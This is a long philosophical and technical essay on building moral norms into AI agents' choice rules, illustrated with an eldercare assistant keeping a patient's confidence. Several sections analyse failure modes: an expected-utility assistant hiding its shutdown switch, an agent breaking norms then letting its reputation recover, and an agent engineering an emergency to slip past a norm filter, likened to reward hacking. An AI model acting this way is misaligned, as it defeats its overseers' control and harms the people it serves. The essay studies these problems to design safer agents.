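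Suppose the neighbours are not involved, but the assistant predicts that if it keeps this promise today, it will break two other promises to Maria next week. Telling the daughter carries a penalty of 5 and keeping quiet a penalty of 10, so it tells her. Someone who thinks the duty applies to each promise as it falls due will reject this result. For the assistant to keep quiet, the ranking has to depend on the time of acting as well as on the agent. If the penalty is 12 for a promise broken now and 5 for one broken later, telling carries a penalty of 12 and keeping quiet still carries 10, so the assistant keeps quiet.

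Next week the two later promises become current, and each then carries the penalty of 12. The assistant is therefore no longer maximising one utility function over its life, and its preferences at different times can conflict. The day before the first promise becomes current, all three still lie in the future and count as 5 each, so the assistant has a reason to commit itself to breaking the first one. Philosophers still disagree about whether consequentialists can explain why it is wrong to break one promise in order to break fewer overall.

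Matching the verdicts also doesn't determine the numbers. In the case with the neighbours, any penalty above 2 for breaking the assistant's own promise makes it keep quiet. Suppose it could instead send the daughter a vague message that would certainly stop the neighbours but might, with probability $p$, give Maria's secret away. With a penalty of $x$ for breaking its promise, the message is worth $-px$ and silence is worth −2. At $x = 5$ the assistant sends the message whenever the risk is below 40 per cent, and at $x = 100$ only when it is below 2 per cent. If the duty is absolute, so that no number of other losses can outweigh a breach, any risk rules the message out, and almost everything the assistant says to the daughter carries some risk. Lazar's project therefore needs a judgment about how bad it is to risk a breach, which can't be derived from verdicts about cases where the outcome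 is certain.

### Brown's argument that some theories have no ranking

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, tries to make consequentializing as easy as possible and then shows that it still fails for some theories. His argument goes as follows:

1. Consequentialism holds that an act is right exactly when it maximises the good. Brown lets "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximised, so nobody can object that a ranking departs from the ordinary meaning of the word.
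2. A theory of the good ranks complete possible worlds. The ranking is transitive, and for any two worlds either one is better or they are equally good.
3. A moral theory is therefore consequentialist only if there is exactly one such ranking whose top available worlds are always the right ones to choose.
4. Every theory that passes this test has three features. *Agent neutrality* means that two agents with the same options have the same right options. *No moral dilemmas* means that at least one option is always right. *Dominance* means that if $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong when both are available, then $y$ is never right when $x$ is available.
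5. Some familiar moral theories lack at least one of these features, so they are not consequentialist.

The fourth premise follows from what a ranking is. The ranking is the same for every agent, a finite list of worlds always has something at the top, and if $x$ ranks above $y$ on one list, it ranks above $y$ on every list that includes both. Brown also proves the converse, that any theory with these three features has exactly one matching ranking.

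The duty to keep one's own promises violates agent neutrality. If the assistant must choose between a world where only it breaks a promise and one where only a neighbour does, it should choose the world where the neighbour does, while the neighbour, given the same options, should choose the other. A single ranking can't match both choices, because it would have to place each world above the other.

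The obvious reply is to rank worlds from each agent's point of view, just as two runners can each aim to win the same race. Brown answers that many different rankings would then fit the same theory, because its verdicts don't determine how a world seen from the assistant's point of view compares with one seen from the neighbour's. There would be no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. This is a good objection to the claim that all morality is about promoting one good, but it need not be a problem for someone building one assistant, who can write the utility function from that assistant's point of view.

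Theories with several absolute prohibitions allow dilemmas. Suppose the assistant has promised Maria to keep quiet about her missed doses and promised her daughter to report every one. If breaking a promise is always wrong, then whatever the assistant does when Maria misses a dose is wrong. A utility maximiser would pick the better of the two options, and its utility function would not mark that choice as wrong. Brown finds dilemmas implausible and thinks consequentialism is more plausible for excluding them.

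His main example against dominance is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being of every alternative. Suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120. The threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold drops to 80, so both 100 and 80 are right. No ranking can put 100 above 80 in the first situation and equal to it in the second.

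### A weaker requirement for machines

Brown's test requires the top of the ranking to contain all the permitted options and no others. An agent can behave well even if its utility function fails this test, as long as the function always leads it to a permitted option. An agent that maximises well-being never violates the 80 per cent theory, although it never uses the freedom the theory allows.

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a polite guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. The guest may take a medium piece when a bigger one is available, but not when the only other piece is small. No ranking of the pieces reproduces this norm, although a guest who ranks smaller pieces higher and always takes the smallest will never break it. An agent that used that guest's ranking to judge other people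 would fault anyone who took the medium piece, even when the norm allowed it.

Some patterns of judgment defeat even the weaker requirement. Dietrich and List adapt one from the philosopher Larry Temkin, with three options and invented totals for how much good each does:

- cure one young person of a terminal illness (5,000)
- save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment (10,000)
- save several billion people from a very slight impairment (15,000).

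Many people would save the 10,000 rather than the one, and might spare the billions a very slight impairment rather than save the 10,000, since each choice does more good overall. But they would save the one young person rather than spare the billions. No utility function can match all three judgments, because it would have to value saving the 10,000 above saving the one, sparing the billions above saving the 10,000, and saving the one above sparing the billions. Someone could reject one of the judgments, but an agent that keeps all three can't choose by ranking these options as described.

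### What finer descriptions lose

One response is to describe the options in more detail. If each description includes the whole list of alternatives, then "the medium piece when the big one is there" and "the medium piece when it isn't" are different options and can have different utilities. Dietrich and List prove that a ranking always exists if each option belongs to only one situation. They consider such a ranking completely uninformative because it only restates the verdicts.

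The main drawback of including the menu in each option's description is that the utility function can no longer predict choices from new menus. Ten options on their own need ten utilities, but they form 5,120 combinations of option and menu, each with its own utility. An assistant that had watched Maria choose from 500 of the menus would have no basis for predicting her choice from the next one, because every option on it would count as new.

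Smaller additions to the description of outcomes weaken a utility function's predictions much less. For example, "a promise that the agent itself breaks now" can occur in many situations, so a utility function that includes this property still predicts what the agent will do in cases nobody has considered. The description has to be detailed enough to distinguish what matters and general enough that the same properties recur.

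It is more controversial whether a ranking that gives the same verdicts as a moral theory also loses the theory's explanation for them. W. D. Ross thought that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong, so its badness can't explain why it is wrong. Christopher Howard makes a related objection about killing. If the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, the reason to refuse seems to be what you owe the sixth person, not your preference for clean hands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Portmore replies that respect for that person can be the reason you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill. The preference then explains why killing is wrong, but it isn't the whole explanation.

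Dreier would say that nothing is lost if the verdicts agree in every possible case. That seems right about conduct, but the condition is hard to meet for a utility function that people write or a machine learns. Suppose the assistant's utility function penalises broken promises and contains nothing else about promises. The assistant can avoid the penalty by keeping its word, but also by never promising anything, or by pestering Maria until she releases it from its promise. Its designers could penalise pestering too, but only if they anticipated it. A person who keeps a promise because of what they owe Maria already has a reason not to pester her into releasing them.

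### Which properties matter, and how they rank

Dietrich and List's own proposal keeps the reasons visible. They specify a moral theory in two parts. One part lists the properties that matter in each context $K$. The other ranks sets of properties against each other. Write $[K]$ for the options available in $K$, and $N(x,K)$ for the properties of option $x$ that matter there. The right options are then

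$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}$$

where $\trianglerighteq$ means "outweighs or ties with". In words, an option is right if the properties that matter about it hold their own against those of every alternative.

The properties can concern how an option relates to its context. Whether choosing a piece of cake is polite, unlike whether the piece is medium-sized, depends on what else is on the plate. The three medical options need only one such property. An option is disrespectful if some available alternative would spare one person a loss far greater than any loss the alternative would cause anyone. Sparing billions a slight impairment is disrespectful when the young person could be cured instead, but not otherwise. If every disrespectful option ranks below every option that isn't disrespectful, and total good decides the rest, all three judgments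 follow from a single consistent ranking of sets of properties.

The framework also shows where theories disagree. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, a captain is about to kill ten people and offers to spare nine if a passer-by called Jim kills the tenth. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. If the theory also includes the property "involves an act of killing by the person choosing" and ranks every option that has it below every option that lacks it, he should refuse. The assistant's promise to Maria could be accounted for by adding a property in the same way.

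A property of an act doesn't have to count for or against it by a fixed amount. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy observes that an act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it when someone is protesting an unjust law. A utility function that adds a separate penalty or bonus for each property can't represent this reversal, but a ranking of whole sets of properties can.

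This doesn't exclude utility maximisation. When the ranking of sets is complete and transitive and there are finitely many sets, a designer can number them in order and have the agent maximise the number. The utilities then belong to options in a context, so the agent has to look at its alternatives before it can evaluate any one of them. (For decisions under risk, the spacing of the numbers again needs a separate justification.)

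The framework must limit which properties count. If any property is allowed, including "being this option in this context", the framework can represent any set of verdicts and so rules nothing out, just as when options are described as finely as possible. Dietrich and List suggest admitting only properties that are natural, simple or salient to people. A machine can use only the properties it can represent, so an assistant without a concept of breaking a promise can't use a theory that mentions one.

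### What a reward function can express

Reinforcement learning usually allows even less detail. A Markov reward function scores each step using only the current state, the action and sometimes the next state, and a policy's score is the expected total. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the paths an agent could take. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or establish that none exists.

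A small example shows how this happens. Suppose Maria wants the assistant to treat her daughter and her son alike. Each of them asks once how she is, and the assistant can tell or keep quiet. Telling both is acceptable and so is telling neither, but telling only one is not. Let $d_T$ and $d_Q$ be the rewards for telling the daughter and for keeping quiet with her, and $s_T$ and $s_Q$ the same for the son. Telling both must beat telling only the daughter, and telling neither must beat telling only the son:

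$$d_T + s_T > d_T + s_Q \qquad\quad d_Q + s_Q > d_Q + s_T$$

The left-hand condition requires $s_T > s_Q$, and the right-hand one requires $s_Q > s_T$. No choice of rewards satisfies both, because equal treatment is a relation between two acts and the reward function scores each act separately.

Designers can fix this by adding a record of the earlier conversation to the state and rewarding the assistant when its second answer matches its first. This works the same way as describing outcomes more finely, and it has a similar drawback. If the assistant has to remember ten yes-or-no facts about what it has promised and to whom, there can be 1,024 times as many states to learn about.

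Knoks and Slavkovik see a problem with giving each action a single reward, which a longer memory doesn't solve. They think the closest moral equivalent of a reward is an action's being good or bad in some respect, and a single reward signal leaves only one such respect. Smoking a cigarette gives immediate pleasure but is bad for one's health, and going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy. A reward function has to combine the good and bad of each action into one number. Barez and Torr (2023) do this explicitly in *Measuring Value Alignment* by scoring a change from −1 to 1 for each value and averaging the scores. A change that scores 0.8 for safety and −0.8 for privacy averages 0, the same as a change that affects neither.

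### Would several rewards be enough?

The natural remedy is to give the agent a vector of rewards, with one number for each value. Knoks and Slavkovik examine such a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues and find it much closer to the structure of moral judgment, because each reward can represent a different way an act can be good. An assistant with separate numbers for health and confidentiality could tell Maria which one it had sacrificed and determine when it owed her an apology.

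The assistant still has to choose one action, so it needs a way to combine the numbers. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues put the values in a fixed order and maximise the most important one before considering the next. Knoks and Slavkovik object that no fixed ranking suits every situation. They are also uneasy that one of the values is "achievement", the agent's own objective. If achievement ranks anywhere above last place, the agent will sometimes put its own success ahead of a moral value.

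A weighted sum is more flexible, because a large loss of one value can outweigh a small gain in another. But it turns the vector back into a single reward, at least for the purpose of choosing. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) found that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks that combine several objectives. It also can't express most tasks that involve an attitude to risk, such as avoiding a small chance of disaster even if the average result is worse, or most tasks that depend on what *could* happen, such as always leaving Maria able to switch the assistant off.

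Suppose on each of two days the assistant can do something worth 10 for Maria's health or something worth 10 for her privacy, and it should neglect neither. One way to express this requirement is to maximise the lower of the two totals. The lower total is 10 if the assistant attends to health on one day and privacy on the other, in either order, and 0 if it attends to the same one on both days. The problem has the same structure as the case of the daughter and the son, so no reward that scores each day separately can express it. A vector can, if the assistant keeps both running totals and compares them before it acts.

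A vector of rewards therefore lets an agent evaluate options in more than one respect, but it doesn't settle how those respects affect each other or when each one counts. If Maria's daughter tricked the assistant into promising to report every missed dose, that promise may give it no reason to do so. A reward for keeping promises will reflect this only if the designers decided beforehand that promises obtained by trickery don't count, or if the agent can work out for itself when a reason stops applying.

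## What does a choice rule with norms built in look like?

An agent that can work out when a reason applies needs a choice rule that can use reasons. Most designs engineers have tested are simpler and treat a norm as one more term in the agent's score.

### Norms as part of the score

The plainest version adds a norm score $N$ to the task reward, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \lambda N(s,a)$$

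Suppose the assistant earns a point for every tablet Maria takes and loses 5 points if it breaks her confidence. It keeps quiet if telling the daughter would lead to 3 extra tablets, but tells her if doing so would lead to 6.

Adding terms for norms to an agent's reward can change its behaviour considerably. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One was rewarded only for the task, and the other also for predictable outcomes, value alignment and "advantage awareness". The second agent performed about as well as language models that followed the same principles, while the first did not.

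Designers often can't write $N$ down, so they have to learn it. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a text classifier for this. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) had trained that classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. The classifier correctly labelled 90.8 per cent of unseen sentences from the comic. Given a description of an act, it returns a score $L_+$ for acceptable and $L_-$ for unacceptable.

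The team tried several ways of using these scores. One multiplies the task reward by their difference. Another leaves the reward alone and multiplies $L_a$, the network's own score for choosing action $a$:

$$R' = R_{\text{task}} \times (L_+ - L_-) \qquad\qquad L'_a = L_a \times (L_+ - L_-)$$

In a text game about a bank robbery, an agent with only the task reward preferred a short route that involved beating an informant and shooting the robbers. Agents with the modified reward almost always took the longer, more decent route. In a game about a post office, the agent stamps forms, and each time it helps someone it misses the chance to score on one form. Agents with the modified reward hardly helped anyone in this game. The agent with reweighted actions helped far more often and earned about 40 per cent of the best task score. Nobody had decided how many stamped forms an act of help is worth,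 so it is unclear whether that result is a success.

Al Nahian and colleagues suspect that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler explanation may be that their formula multiplies the task reward by the norm score, so helping a customer, which earns no task reward, earns nothing whatever its norm score. The reweighting formula, as printed, can also favor acts that violate norms, because a network's scores can be negative. If the network gives "tell the daughter" a score of −2 and the classifier rates the act at −1.5, the product is +3, and the assistant becomes more likely to tell her.

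### A reputation that recovers

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, separate norms that the agent must never break from norms that it may occasionally break. Mandatory rules, such as speed limits, work as a filter. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one instead. The system learns social norms, such as how sharply to accelerate, from examples of behaviour, and they affect the agent's reputation $w$, a number between 0 and 1. The reward then becomes

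$$R' = \begin{cases} w\,R_{\text{task}} & \text{if } R_{\text{task}} \geq 0 \\ (2-w)\,R_{\text{task}} & \text{if } R_{\text{task}} < 0 \end{cases}$$

When its reputation is 0, the agent gains nothing from success and loses twice as much from failure. Its reputation drops immediately when it breaks a social norm and recovers gradually while it behaves well.

In one test, an agent has to reach a goal worth 100 points, and the social norm is to keep off the lawn. The table shows the total reward for three paths, depending on how long a ruined reputation takes to recover.

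| Steps to full recovery | Path that breaks the norm most | Path that breaks it less | Path that avoids the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The agent stays off the grass only when its reputation takes at least nine steps to recover. If recovery is faster, it can cross the grass, behave well for a while and still collect most or all of the 100 points. Maria's assistant could exploit the same delay. If it tells the daughter today and the benefit arrives next month, its reputation will have recovered by then.

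In the *HAVA* traffic experiment, a car had to cross a busy junction, which took simulated human drivers between 217 and 225 time steps. With mandatory rules alone, the car accelerated aggressively and finished in 150 steps. With learned norms alone, it accelerated like the drivers but broke the safety rules and crossed without stopping. With both the rules and the learned norms, and slow recovery, it took 225 steps, and its speeds did not differ significantly from the drivers'. The "human" data came from the simulator's own driving model, so the result shows that the method can reproduce that model, but nobody has yet shown that real drivers would find the car considerate.

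### Why a price differs from a norm

Apart from the mandatory rules in HAVA, all these designs attach a penalty to breaking a norm and weigh it against what the agent would gain. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that this misrepresents many norms. They describe an assistant that negotiates a deal by email and must keep its employer's private messages confidential. Leaking a message might rescue the deal. Under the norm, that gain is no reason to leak at all, but an agent that weighs it against a penalty treats it as a reason that isn't yet strong enough.

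A norm that excludes some reasons need not be absolute. If a private message reveals a threat to someone's life, the assistant may be right to forward it, but it can't justify the leak by pointing to the deal. Similarly, the assistant might be justified in telling Maria's daughter to keep Maria safe, but not to raise its own score for tablets taken.

The same paper applies this criticism to Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful subject to a limit on harm. Training adjusts a penalty for harm until the limit holds on average. A model that breached someone's privacy in an average of one in a hundred conversations would satisfy such a limit, although that person would still lose their privacy.

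Some norms work like prices. Most people accept that a driver in a hurry may risk a speeding fine. The objection to treating norms this way applies to those that protect people from being used for someone else's purposes, and confidentiality seems to be one of them. A utility function could still reproduce many of the same verdicts, but its designers would have to leave out the gains that these norms exclude from consideration.

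### Ordered objectives

Designers can stop a gain from outweighing a norm by putting the objectives in a fixed order, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did. The agent keeps the options that do best on the first objective and lets the next one choose among them:

$$A_1 = \arg\max_{a \in A}\, U_1(a) \qquad\qquad A_2 = \arg\max_{a \in A_1}\, U_2(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available options, and any further objectives are applied in the same way. Let $U_1$ count the confidences the assistant keeps and $U_2$ measure Maria's health. The first step rules out telling the daughter, however much good it would do, because it breaks a confidence. Staying silent and asking Maria again tie on $U_1$, so the assistant chooses between them on $U_2$ and asks her again.

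Nayebi proposed an agent of this kind in 2025. It ranks deference to people near the top of its objectives and its ordinary task at the bottom. A weighted sum can produce the same ranking if the weights are far enough apart and the lower objectives have limits. If health scores run from 0 to 100 with a weight of 1, and a breach lowers $U_1$ by 1, any weight above 100 on $U_1$ ensures that no gain in health can outweigh a breach.

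This equivalence fails once outcomes are uncertain. With a weight of 101, a message that has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret loses 1.01 points on average, so a health gain of 2 points outweighs the risk. A strict order rejects the message if staying silent is even slightly less risky. It would also reject asking Maria a question if there were a 0.1 per cent chance of her daughter overhearing. Exact ties are rare when an agent works with estimated probabilities, so the lower objectives would hardly ever matter. Practical methods therefore count options as tied if they are close enough, as *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* points out. This again allows small trade-offs between the norm and the task.

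Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings also applies here. An assistant that always ranks confidentiality above health stays silent even about the insulin, while one that always ranks health first reports even the vitamin.

### Leaving some options unranked

An agent may also have no preference between certain options, and Thornley has proposed using this to make agents accept being switched off. His agent ranks possible futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but has no preference between futures in which it shuts down at different times.

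When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time $t$. Option $X$ rules out option $Y$ if

$$E[U \mid X, t] \geq E[U \mid Y, t] \text{ for every } t$$

and the inequality is strict for at least one $t$. Suppose Maria may switch the assistant off on Wednesday or let it run until Sunday, and the assistant can reduce the chance of an early shutdown by hiding the switch. Hiding it takes some effort, which lowers the value of its other work by 1.

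| | Leave the switch alone | Hide the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it shuts down on Wednesday | 10 | 9 |
| Value if it shuts down on Sunday | 20 | 19 |
| Probability of shutting down on Wednesday | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 15 | 18.5 |

An expected utility maximiser hides the switch because doing so makes the longer, more valuable future more likely. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because hiding it is worse if shutdown comes on Wednesday and also worse if it comes on Sunday. The agent doesn't treat the higher chance of a longer future as a reason to hide it.

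The result holds only if hiding the switch leaves the assistant worse off. If the assistant could gain 2 points by reusing parts of the switch, hiding it would be better at both times and the rule would favour hiding it. Carey found a similar weakness in giving an agent exactly the reward it would have received by continuing.

A gap in preferences also differs from a duty. If the assistant has no preference between Maria's privacy and her health, then silence, asking and telling may all remain acceptable, since each does better than the others in some respect. The assistant can't claim that one option is best, but the gap doesn't forbid it from telling the daughter.

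### Letting reasons decide

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, make the agent reason about what it ought to do before it considers its task. They use the philosopher John Horty's logic, in which a reason is a default rule, one that holds unless something stronger defeats it. A theory in this logic has the form $\langle W, D, <\rangle$, where $W$ contains the facts, $D$ contains the default rules, which lead from a fact to a type of action, and $<$ orders those rules by priority.

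The agent looks for a set of rules $S$ that it can consistently act on. Each rule in the set has to meet three conditions, and every rule that meets them has to be in the set:

- The facts trigger it, which means that its starting condition is true.
- The other rules in $S$ don't require the opposite.
- No triggered rule with higher priority requires the opposite.

Horty calls such a set a proper scenario. The agent then removes every next step that is incompatible with a rule in $S$, and takes the step with the highest expected task reward from those that remain:

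$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \bigcap_{\delta \in S} T(\delta)} Q(a)$$

$T(\delta)$ is the set of steps that comply with rule $\delta$, and $Q(a)$ is the task reward the agent expects from step $a$.

Maria's assistant might have two rules: if someone has asked for confidentiality, don't tell, and if someone's life is in danger, alert the family. The second has priority. When she skips a vitamin, only the first rule applies, so the assistant may not tell the daughter, and the task reward decides between silence and asking. When she skips insulin, both rules apply, the second defeats the first, and the assistant has to alert the family. The design therefore treats confidentiality as a reason that another reason can defeat, while the number of tablets at stake never affects what is permitted.

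### The bridge and the drowning person

The paper's example is a delivery robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless somebody helps. The robot also pushes anyone in its way off the bridge. Its two rules are to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. Suppose someone on the bridge is blocking the robot's way to someone who is drowning.

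1. The facts trigger both rules.
2. The robot looks for a next step that complies with both. A rescue requires moving south onto the bridge, which is incompatible with waiting, so it adds to its facts that it can't do both.
3. It hasn't learned a priority yet. Waiting and rescuing each form a proper scenario, and it picks one at random. Suppose it picks waiting.
4. The filter removes the move south, and the robot chooses from its remaining actions.
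5. A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, tells the robot that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning.
6. The robot already has that rule, so it only adds that rescuing has priority over waiting. In the same situation, it will now attempt the rescue.

If the robot had lacked the rule, the judge's comment would have added it. People find this sort of correction natural, since they often tell each other what they should have done and why. It also carries more information than a score. The assistant can't tell from a penalty of 5 for staying silent whether the problem was the insulin, the daughter's worry or the time of day.

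A robot that learns this way starts without any moral rules, so it has to make a mistake before it learns one, and it may settle a matter of life and death at random. What it learns also depends on how the judge phrases the reason. If Maria's doctor says the assistant should have told her daughter "because Maria missed a dose", the assistant will report missed vitamins too. If two judges disagree, the robot could end up with two rules, each ranked above the other. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the problem of inconsistent feedback and leave it to later work.

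An overridden rule also has no further effect in the filter. After the assistant decides to alert the family about the insulin, nothing in the filter requires it to reveal as little as possible or to let Maria know. The designers would need to add rules for what the assistant owes her afterwards. This is at least possible, because the theory still contains the confidentiality rule and the fact that triggered it.

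The rules also can't refer to one another, so no rule can cancel the promise that Maria's daughter obtained by trickery. A judge could add the rule "if someone tricked you, keep quiet" and give it priority. This would produce the right conduct here, but it makes the trick a reason for silence instead of cancelling the promise. The new rule might therefore also wrongly defeat some other good reason to tell the daughter.

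### What happened when somebody built one

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. A reasoning unit works out the robot's obligations and passes them to specialised components. A filter keeps the robot from pushing people off the bridge, and a separately trained neural network carries out rescues.

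This division of labour makes sense because a filter is better at preventing acts than at completing tasks. If the filter checks only that the next step could begin a rescue, the robot might keep taking such steps without ever reaching the person in the water.

In the initial tests, the robot learned its reasons from feedback and then behaved as they required. Dargasz also compared the reason-based approach with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which uses separate rewards for the delivery and for moral conduct, and concluded that the comparison supported the reason-based approach. The experiments revealed limitations in both the design and this implementation.

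The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the results show that the robot can learn a consistent set of rules from a teacher that already has one, in a world where "on the bridge" and "in the water" are unambiguous. The tests leave open how the robot would handle feedback from Maria, her daughter and her doctor.

In one example from the thesis, rescuing ranks above not pushing, so the robot may push one person into the water to save another. Dargasz considers this arguably sound reasoning, but many people would want to know how likely each person was to survive. The thesis discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem, and suggests using expected outcomes to help set priorities.

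### GRACE and the flattening problem

GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) extends the idea to agents of almost any kind. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) start from what they call the flattening problem. People distinguish several kinds of "ought", including what would get a job done, what is in someone's own interest, what morality requires and what the law requires. Most artificial agents compress all of these into one policy that maps internal states to actions.

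The paper argues that when norms exist only implicitly in an agent's policy, nobody can see which consideration led to a decision, so the people affected can't effectively challenge it. Engineers also have to check the whole policy because they can't test its moral part separately, and the norms tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. These claims are plausible for large neural networks, but the paper supports them by argument and doesn't measure how much better a system with a separate moral part does.

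GRACE divides the choice into three stages:

$$\Phi = \mathrm{Moral}(o) \qquad a' = \mathrm{Decide}(\Phi, o) \qquad a = \mathrm{Guard}(a', \Phi, o)$$

A moral module uses Horty's logic to derive a set $\Phi$ of permissible types of action, such as "protect this information", from an observation $o$. A decision module, which contains the original agent, proposes the specific action $a'$ that best serves the agent's task within those limits. A guard blocks the proposal if it doesn't comply. A moral advisor outside the system corrects mistakes by giving reasons, as the judge does in the bridge example.

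The paper's example is a therapy assistant based on a language model. Its initial rules are to protect private information and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

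The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The theory doesn't rank reporting the danger against following the patient's wish, so the moral module permits both. The decision module has to choose, and may consider how real the danger is, whether help would work, and what serves its own objective. So in the hardest case, the module built to pursue the task settles the moral question. An advisor could add a priority afterwards, but by then the patient might be dead. A safer design could refer unresolved conflicts to a person whenever there is time.

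GRACE also has to assume an answer to how moral and practical "oughts" combine. The moral module acts first and the task never overrides it, so the architecture puts morality above usefulness. This seems right for confidences and threats to life. It is less obviously right for minor moral reasons. For example, Maria might not want to hear from the assistant before nine, when a great deal of useful work depends on a call at 8:50.

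The evidence is still illustrative. The paper works through the therapy cases by hand and refers to two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues planned to measure how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it complies and whether real people can teach it, but had not yet done so.

### Recognising which acts a norm covers

Like any filter, the designs based on Horty's logic depend on the agent's concepts. Baum and colleagues assume that somebody has already listed which movements comply with each obligation in every state. Such a list is easy to make for a small grid with six possible actions, but much harder for Maria's assistant, which can send any sentence. Even a suggestion like "Perhaps ask your mother how she's getting on with her tablets" could reveal as much as a direct report.

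GRACE makes this problem central to its design, treating it as the step from specific actions to the types of action that norms refer to. In one of its cases, the decision module proposes calling a number to report an emergency, and the guard rejects the call if the number isn't an emergency number. Few real cases allow such a simple check, and GRACE acknowledges that in some settings the guard can only estimate how likely an action is to comply with the norms.

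The comic-strip classifier shows that a learned check can fail badly outside the material it was trained on. In the experiments by Al Nahian and colleagues, its average scores rated "go south" as more unacceptable than acceptable (0.365 against 0.279) and "shoot robbers" as more acceptable than unacceptable (0.324 against 0.289). Wording also affected the agents' behavior. When the researchers replaced one set of descriptions with another, an agent that had strongly preferred decent actions began to mix them with others.

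An agent that learns to pursue its task within a filter may also find ways around it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it with reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Alcaraz's system combines a learning agent with advisors that argue about whether a norm applies, so an exception can set a norm aside. In some tests, the agent could bring about the exception itself. Suppose Maria's assistant may tell her daughter only if Maria's life is in danger, and earns points when the daughter helps. The assistant could stop reminding Maria about her insulin until her life is in danger, and a filter that checks only the act of telling would then allow the call.

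### Constraints under risk

Even if the assistant recognises every act correctly, it can rarely be certain what an act will do. An absolute ban on risking Maria's secret would rule out almost any message to her daughter. One alternative is to set a limit, such as forbidding any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of revealing the secret.

It now considers two messages, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of doing so. Each message is permissible on its own. The chance that at least one of them reveals the secret is

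$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$$

or 7.84 per cent, so sending both is forbidden. The assistant may send the first and may send the second, but may not do both. If it checks messages one at a time, it will send both and break the limit. After 17 such messages, the secret is more likely to be out than not. Jackson and Smith raised this problem in 2006 for moral theories with absolute prohibitions.

The designers could try to fix this by applying the limit to everything the assistant does over a longer period, such as a year, but then a trivial message in January could use up most of the allowance and prevent an important one in June. They would also have to decide whether Maria and her neighbours share one allowance, and whether a second assistant in the house gets its own. Each choice changes what the assistant may do today, even though the risk of today's message stays the same.

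An expected penalty avoids the inconsistency because the total is the same whether the assistant evaluates the messages together or separately. If the penalty for a breach is 100 points, the expected penalty is 4 for each message and 8 for the pair, counting a separate breach for each message. But a large enough gain can again outweigh the norm, so a gain of more than 8 points justifies sending both. Under a strict order, no gain can outweigh the norm, but the assistant always prefers the option with the lowest chance of a breach, even if the difference is tiny and the loss to Maria is large.

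GRACE has the same difficulty. The decision module may estimate the probability that an action complies, and the guard may have to do the same, but the paper doesn't specify how high that probability must be or over what period it should count. Horty's logic can't supply that threshold, because it reasons from facts that are either true or false. A designer could combine the approaches, for example by excluding gains such as tablets taken and then weighing only the moral risks against each other. The assistant would then never risk Maria's secret to raise its score, but it might do so to protect her health, and someone would still have to decide how much risk to the secret her health justifies.

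### Is a moral module part of the agent?

A separate moral module may look like another external constraint. Jahn and colleagues describe GRACE as a containment architecture that leaves the original agent unmodified, and Alcaraz compares such systems to Pinocchio, who chases rewards while Jiminy Cricket acts as his conscience. GRACE's core agent gives no weight to Maria's confidence, so it might tell her daughter at once if an engineer removed the module. With the module in place, the core agent has an incentive to look for permitted acts that achieve almost the same thing, as Soares's machines did when somebody banned one route to their goal.

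The opposing argument is that the assistant Maria deals with is the whole system, which can't act without consulting its norms. The moral module determines which acts are permissible before the decision module compares them, and it can pass on its reasons. This makes the norms part of the system's decision procedure, unlike those of an ethical governor that receives only the final output. People also have separable capacities for desire and self-restraint, and we don't conclude that self-restraint is outside the person.

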